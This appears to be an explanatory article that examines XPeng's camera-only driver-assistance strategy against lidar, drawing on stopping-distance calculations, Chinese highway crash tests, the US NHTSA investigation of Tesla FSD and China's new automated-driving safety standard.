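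Lidar can help train a system that will drive without it. The 2025 railway study used lidar measurements during training to improve a network that then estimated distance from a single camera. XPeng could in principle do the same with recordings from its older Max cars or from a few test vehicles.

Kothari's more charitable reading is that XPeng hadn't designed its new model for lidar, and that adding it later could mean re-engineering the whole system. This seems to be what Yuan meant, but it makes the argument partly circular: lidar data is useless to XPeng's model because XPeng chose to build a model that doesn't use it.

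XPeng still had a reasonable case for that choice. All its cars had cameras, but only the more expensive ones ever had lidar. A model that needs only video can therefore learn from every suitable car instead of just those with lidar. XPeng seems to have applied the same logic to its humanoid robot, IRON. 何 and 焦 report that XPeng gave the robot only cameras mainly so that its model would improve faster as the data grew.

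An insider said that lidar had been expensive and that its data "always" conflicted with other data. An employee added that every extra sensor needs calibrating so that its measurements line up with the camera images. This is easy on a single demonstration robot, but in mass production small errors in sensor placement cause a lot of trouble. Carmakers face the same problem. XPeng has reduced it but not eliminated it, because the P7+ still combines its cameras with 15 radar and ultrasonic sensors.

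Two other Chinese companies, Li Auto and Xiaomi, are developing VLA models, according to the commentary *激光雷达不是护城河* (2026), and both sell cars with lidar. So a carmaker can pursue this kind of AI and keep the sensor, though the lidar data may not go into the VLA model itself.

### Range, rain and reaction time

Yuan also argued that cameras perform better than lidar. According to China Automotive News, in 2025 she called the idea that lidar can see far a "false proposition", citing lidar's physical characteristics, its behaviour in bad weather and how efficiently its data can be processed.

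She has a point about detail. Suppose a lidar sends out pulses 0.1 degrees apart. At 150 metres they land about 26 centimetres apart, so about seven hit a car 1.8 metres wide across its width. In the image from the narrow 30-degree camera assumed earlier, the same car is 86 pixels wide, which makes it much easier to recognise. But each lidar point includes a measured distance, so lidar is still better at locating the car.

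Yuan said XPeng's tests showed lidar's effective range dropping below 30 metres in heavy rain, with five times as much noise close to the sensor. The article doesn't give the rainfall rate, the lidar model, the target, or any results for cameras in the same rain.

Basic optics suggests that 30 metres is far from typical. A lidar pulse crosses the rain or fog twice, so its echo's strength is proportional to e^(−2αd)/d², where d is the distance and α measures how strongly the rain or fog scatters light. Light reaching a camera crosses it once, and an object's contrast falls as e^(−αd). Meteorologists put the limit of visibility at the distance where contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3/α.

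The formula gives a range of about 106 metres, when rain reduces visibility to 500 metres, for a lidar that can detect a car at 200 metres in clear air. The range would fall to 30 metres only if visibility dropped to about 47 metres. That happens in thick fog rather than ordinary heavy rain, and a camera would also detect very little in it.

The formula leaves out false echoes from drops near the sensor and water on the sensor's cover, which blocks or bends the beam. Yuan's fivefold increase in noise is an effect of this kind, so a particular lidar's range could well have dropped to 30 metres in a particular downpour. But water on a camera lens is a problem too. XPeng would need to publish results for both sensors in the same conditions to show that cameras are the better choice in rain.

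Yuan's argument about processing is more persuasive. According to 何 and 焦, she wrote in 2025 that removing lidar simplified the computation and cut the system's response time by almost half. If the response time fell from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds, a car at 108 km/h would react three metres sooner. But XPeng gave only the proportion in that statement, not the actual times. It was also changing its driving software in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing lidar.

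He Xiaopeng made a bolder case for cameras in 2025, predicting that they would be able to spot a displaced manhole cover or a nail that could puncture a tyre, which lidar would struggle to do. A nail five centimetres long and four millimetres thick, lying across the road 30 metres ahead, would be about 12 pixels wide and one pixel high in the narrow camera's image. At 108 km/h the car would reach it in one second. Cameras might spot the nail in good light at city speeds, but it would be very difficult on a highway. Unnamed industry insiders replied that engineers could also make lidar precise enough for specific tasks like these, and that cameras still have trouble with glare, darkness and objects the same colour as their background.

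### Did XPeng reach its takeover target?

In August 2024, He Xiaopeng told investors that by the second half of 2025, XPeng's mass-produced cars would need only one manual takeover per "several hundred kilometers" in cities. He described this as equal to the world's best robotaxis.

XPeng has not shown that it met this target. In 2026 it released the distilled VLA's takeover results as percentage improvements, so readers can't tell from them how far a car travels between takeovers. The second-generation VLA reached customers only in March 2026, after the deadline. In May, Internet Info Agency reported that XPeng had abandoned its combination of conventional software engineering and AI because it believed a new architecture was the key to driverless cars.

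The Beijing media drive in 2026, in which testers intervened twice in an XPeng during the evening rush hour, also suggests a shortfall. Even if the car averaged 30 km/h for three hours, it would have covered only 90 kilometres, or 45 per intervention. A proper test would be much longer, because testers would have to drive about 900 kilometres in representative city traffic without a takeover to be 95% confident that a car needs fewer than one per 300 kilometres.

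XPeng has made progress towards driverless cars since then. Its robotaxis completed more than 2,000 trips in internal tests, and in October 2026 it received permission to run Level 4 demonstration services throughout Guangzhou, 黄 reported. But on its November earnings call, XPeng still described Level 4 driving in the cars it sells to consumers as the final goal.

### Will the dispute be over by 2027?

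In August 2025, He Xiaopeng predicted that the choice between cameras and lidar might no longer be an issue by 2027. He thought earlier camera systems had performed poorly because they had too little computing power, too few pixels and too low a frame rate, and did not process changes in a scene over time well. He said computing power for driver assistance had grown tenfold in five years and would grow at least tenfold again in the next five to ten. He therefore expected most carmakers to choose cameras.

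Others quoted in the same China Automotive News article disagreed. Lu thought the two approaches would probably develop side by side, because cameras still couldn't match lidar in certain situations. Executives at the car-parts maker Valeo and Huawei, both of which sell lidar, said Level 3 and Level 4 cars would need it.

Regulators have not adopted the lidar makers' view. According to Gasgoo, the first cars to receive Level 3 permits in China, in December 2025, included the Arcfox Alpha S, which had several lidars, and the Changan Shenlan SL03, which used a camera-based system. In June 2026, a video blogger claimed that a new national standard would require lidar at Level 4. XPeng's Yu Tao called this fake news, and 九派财经's *L3必须双冗余、L4必须加激光雷达* (2026) confirmed that the draft standard didn't mention lidar. The standard's proposed start date is 1 July 2027.

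Carmakers' lidar installations rose through 2025 and 2026, contrary to He's forecast. At a briefing in May 2026, he still maintained that cars no longer needed lidar. His colleague Liu Xianming said at the same briefing that the need for lidar depended on each manufacturer's technology and that there was no universal answer, Aya reported. Liu's position is easier to defend, and it allows for both approaches to continue well beyond 2027.

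## Is a car without lidar less safe?

Lidar probably makes a car safer in some situations, especially on a dark highway with a stopped, unlit vehicle ahead. It is much harder to tell whether XPeng's cars are less safe overall without it. Road tests compare whole cars, which differ in software as well as sensors, and few crash figures separate cars by sensor.

### The critics and what they sell

Li Xiang, chief executive of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, made the most concrete case for lidar in December 2024, a month after the P7+ went on sale. He said drivers on Chinese highways at night come across lorries with broken tail lights, sometimes parked in the main lanes. On an unlit road, he said, a camera can detect objects at "slightly more than 100 meters" at best, while lidar can detect them at 200, according to Moomoo's *Tesla Would Use LiDAR If Elon Musk Ever Drove on China's Highways*.

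Li was talking about Tesla, not XPeng. CleanTechnica's *Li Auto CEO Thinks Autonomous Cars Need Lidar in China* reported that he believed Elon Musk would have kept a lidar at the front of his cars if he had driven on Chinese highways late at night. Li Auto has a reason to defend lidar because it uses it in its cars, but it doesn't sell the sensors to other carmakers.

In June 2026 Zhan Kun, who leads Li Auto's work on foundation models, called Tesla's FSD the best system in the industry, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla rival Li Auto says Elon Musk still has one major edge*. This doesn't contradict Li Xiang, because a camera-based system can drive better than its rivals most of the time and still detect a dark lorry too late.

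Jin Yuzhi of Huawei and Gu Jianmin of the French parts maker Valeo both say that Level 3 and Level 4 cars need lidar, but they have more to gain from the claim. Huawei supplied 32.3% of the lidars in new Chinese cars in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Two Auto Units Join Hands on Lidar* (2026) reported that the company launched a new lidar in March that adds up to 20,000 yuan to the price of a car. Valeo developed the Scala, which SAE (2019) said was claimed to be the first laser scanner for volume car production. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but neither man gave test results to support the claim that these cars need lidar.

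Huawei has also sold driver assistance without lidar. In 2024 it launched ADS SE, a cheaper version of its system for cars priced at around 150,000 yuan. China Automotive News reported that ADS SE could keep a car in its lane in cities and follow a route on highways. This is consistent with Jin's claim, which was about Levels 3 and 4.

Huawei has since added lidar to some cheaper cars. Lower-priced versions of the Aito M7, which uses Huawei's system, relied on cameras alone until the 2025 model added a lidar behind the windscreen. According to TechInsights' *2025 Aito M7 Incabin Limera (LiDAR+Camera) Deep Dive Teardown* (2026), the new sensor helps the car detect obstacles in low light, which was Li Xiang's concern.

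XPeng's executives have replied to such criticism in general terms:

- **On range:** Yuan Tingting's case against lidar rested mainly on heavy rain, which doesn't answer Li's point about a clear, dark night.
- **On darkness:** He Xiaopeng said in May 2026 that the lidar-free approach depended on how well the second-generation VLA coped with darkness, extreme weather and complex roads. He argued that powerful computers, large models and densely packed sensors could achieve good results.
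- **On Levels 3 and 4:** XPeng is building robotaxis without lidar. Liu Xianming added that users care about how well a car drives, not about its list of sensors.

Hu Jianyao, the researcher at the industry ministry's institute, thought cameras were already good enough for commuting in cities and that lidar could serve as a backup on more complex roads.

### Can the car stop in time?

Li's figures matter because 100 metres is close to the distance a car needs to stop from 120 km/h, the usual speed limit on Chinese expressways. If a car travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, the car travels 17 metres during a half-second delay before it starts to brake.

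The table shows what happens if the software first notices a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead and the car can't change lanes.

| Braking | Stopping distance from 120 km/h | Result if the car notices the lorry at 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road, hard braking) | 86 metres | Stops 14 metres short |
| 6 m/s² (less grip or gentler braking) | 109 metres | Hits the lorry at about 38 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 156 metres | Hits the lorry at about 76 km/h |

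A car that detects the lorry at 200 metres stops in time in all three cases. If Li's figures are right, a camera's range at night is marginal, and whether the car stops in time depends on the road surface. Every extra tenth of a second of delay also adds 3.3 metres to the stopping distance, so a camera system that needs several frames to confirm a detection could easily use up the 14-metre margin.

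A supervising driver can't make up for this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 143 metres to stop at the middle braking rate, and so will also hit the lorry if they first see it at 100 metres. XPeng could make up for some of the lost range by having the car drive more slowly on dark or slippery roads. The car can stop within 100 metres from 114 km/h when braking at 6 m/s², and from 95 km/h at 4 m/s².

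Li's figures are round numbers, and he didn't say which camera or headlights they applied to. A camera's range on an unlit road also depends on the lens and on how well the back of the lorry reflects light. The P7+ has a forward radar, which works in the dark, but its resolution is too low to easily distinguish a stopped lorry from a sign or a bridge. XPeng could settle this by publishing the distance at which the P7+ detects an unlit lorry.

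### Dongchedi's highway and city tests

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a car-review platform owned by ByteDance, tested 36 cars with the state broadcaster CCTV. Its testers closed a section of highway and staged six dangerous situations at around 120 km/h. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) lists them:

1. The car in front changes lanes suddenly and reveals a stopped car.
2. Roadworks block the lane at short notice.
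3. At night, roadworks force a merge beside a lorry that juts into the lane.
4. At night, a car with its lights off blocks two lanes.
5. A car joins the highway and cuts across into the left lane.
6. A dummy boar crosses the road.

Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* gives the scores for each model. These are the ones most relevant to XPeng's decision:

| Car | Lidar | Situations passed |
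|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | No | 5 of 6 |
| Tesla Model X | No | 5 of 6 |
| XPeng G6 | Not specified | 3 of 6 |
| Aito M9 | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| XPeng P7+ | No | 0 of 4 |
| Leapmotor C10 | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The Model 3 failed only the boar test, so it passed both night tests using cameras alone. The Leapmotor, which had lidar, drove into the back of the lorry. Lidar was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to pass tests much like the situation Li Xiang described.

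The P7+ failed every highway situation it faced. The G6 did better, but XPeng sold that model with lidar until early 2025 and without it afterwards, so its score isn't evidence for or against lidar.

There were also too few runs to rank cars reliably. The two XPengs passed three of their ten runs combined, and the G6 had all three passes. If the cars were equally good and the situations equally hard, this would happen by chance one time in six.

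The test drew heavy criticism, some of it fair. The advertised total of 216 simulated crashes is correct only if all 36 cars faced all six situations, but ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counted 183 highway runs. Some cars dropped out after damage, and for some of the harder situations the testers used only the best car from each brand. The weather was good throughout, so the test couldn't show how either kind of car performs in fog or heavy rain.

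Dongchedi then tested 26 cars in nine city situations. The P7+ was one of 11 that hit child-sized dummies running out from behind stopped scooters, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. The Model X did best, avoiding a collision in eight of the nine, and two cars with Huawei's system came next.

Hitting the dummies was a serious failure for the P7+, but the lack of lidar probably doesn't explain it. The testers ran this test at low speed in daylight, conditions in which cameras work well. Some cars slowed down before the dummies moved, which requires software that predicts that children near a road may run into it.

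### Why these tests can't isolate lidar

Dongchedi's testers compared complete cars, whose software, brakes, tyres and cameras all affected the results. On the highway, the test driver often said that the cars were following too closely. Many cars also swerved before braking and lost time they needed to stop. A car could make these bad driving decisions even with perfect distance measurements.

Scores varied widely even within one brand. The Aito M9 passed three situations, the cheaper M7 passed two, and the M8 passed one. The M7 got past the lorry at the roadworks, but the M9 did not. Differences this large between related cars could easily hide the effect of a single sensor.

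A fair test would compare the same car with and without lidar over many runs, using software trained properly for each version. The highway study *TruckDrive* came closer by testing different models on the same recordings, but it measured how well they located objects, not how often they would have crashed.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing body, has compared the Volvo EX90, which had lidar, with the similar Polestar 3, which it had tested without lidar. The results closely matched, but Euro NCAP said that the lidar played no part in the Volvo's score. The match therefore shows only that a car can do well in these tests without using lidar.

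In 2025 Euro NCAP rated XPeng's G9 "Good" for assisted driving, with 71% for assistance. The test car may well have been one of the lidar-free European G9s, though this isn't stated in the published ratings. The ratings cover more than sensing and crash avoidance. In Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, a Tesla Model S scored 94% for safety backup but only 30% for assistance, and Euro NCAP criticised Tesla for misleading drivers with the name Autopilot.

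刘 thought that the P7+ drove much better on highways than on crowded Shanghai streets, and that it braked early for cars that slowed down or drifted into its path. This is encouraging for ordinary driving, but the same model did badly in Dongchedi's staged highway emergencies three months later.

All these results also predate XPeng's second-generation VLA. The new software may have fixed some of the failures, but only repeating the tests could confirm this.

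### The US investigation of Tesla

The best official evidence about camera-only driving in poor visibility comes from the United States, where the road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. The conditions included glare and airborne obstructions such as dust.

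Tesla's software is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either missed the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. In some of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, but its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

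In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars and added six more incidents to examine. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many miles Tesla's cars have covered in each driving mode. It also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links to Tesla's decision to remove radar. News coverage up to early December 2026 showed no recall and no closure of the case.

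The investigation applies only partly to XPeng. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, whereas the P7+ also has radar to help in dust and fog, and LOFIC cameras to help with glare. But XPeng's cars still rely on cameras for most detection, so they too must detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver in time.

A count of nine crashes also isn't a crash rate. NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove in similar conditions, and how often comparable cars with radar or lidar crashed in those conditions. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

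### Do crash rates by sensor exist?

In S&P Global's *Hesai expands China’s autonomy and lidar technology into Europe*, the lidar maker Hesai cited figures it attributed to Li Auto showing that lidar reduces ordinary accidents by 20% and fatal highway accidents by 90%.

These figures warrant a lot of caution because Hesai sells lidar, Li Auto uses it, and the interview gives neither the number of crashes nor the method. Fatal crashes are rare, so a large percentage reduction can reflect very few crashes. If cars without lidar had ten fatal crashes and cars with lidar had one over the same distance, the reduction would be 90%. One more crash among the cars with lidar would lower it to 80%. Cars with lidar also tend to cost more and may have better brakes, newer software and different drivers, any of which could affect crash rates.

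Public crash records don't settle whether a car without lidar is less safe. US carmakers must report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but the published reports omit important details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in these records and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted reports.

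XPeng is better placed than most companies to produce a useful figure, because it has sold the G6, G9 and X9 both with and without lidar. It could compare the two versions' crash rates per million kilometres on similar roads at similar times of day. Some of the cars would still have different software, but the comparison would be much fairer than one between brands.

### What Chinese regulators require

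Chinese regulators have not required lidar for automated driving. The camera-based Changan Shenlan SL03 received a Level 3 permit in December 2025, which contradicts Gu's view that every Level 3 car needs lidar.

Approval for a Level 3 car can come with a low maximum speed, so it doesn't settle the argument about dark highways. With a half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 23 metres, which is well within even a modest camera range.

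The false lidar rumour of June 2026 was about a draft of GB 44721, a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The blogger also claimed the standard would require both cameras and millimetre-wave radar at Level 3, but reporters cited by 九派财经 found no mention of millimetre-wave radar in the draft either.

The blogger may have misread the rules on redundancy. According to Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026), the draft required backups for steering, braking, power and control systems, so that one failure couldn't disable the car. It didn't require a second type of sensor.

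The draft set performance thresholds for sensing. The car had to cover 9 metres to each side and detect objects ahead at distances that increased with speed. It also had to compensate when the environment weakened its sensors. XPeng's Yu Tao compared this approach to battery safety rules, which set a level of safety without specifying the battery chemistry.

A Level 3 car also had to keep checking that the driver could take over. 杭州网's *假消息！小鹏高管回应L4级强制加激光雷达* (2026) reports that the car had to use at least two indicators, covering no more than 30 seconds, and ask the driver to intervene if the seat belt was unfastened for more than a second.

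Regulators approved GB 44721 on 30 July 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the industry ministry's announcement, an automated system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and independent testing organisations will check its abilities in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. The announcement does not mention any required sensor.

The standard covers Level 4 vehicles such as XPeng's robotaxi, which will have to meet the same thresholds as rivals with lidar. It doesn't apply to XNGP, which is Level 2, so it won't show whether the cars XPeng sells today would stop for the lorry Li Xiang described.
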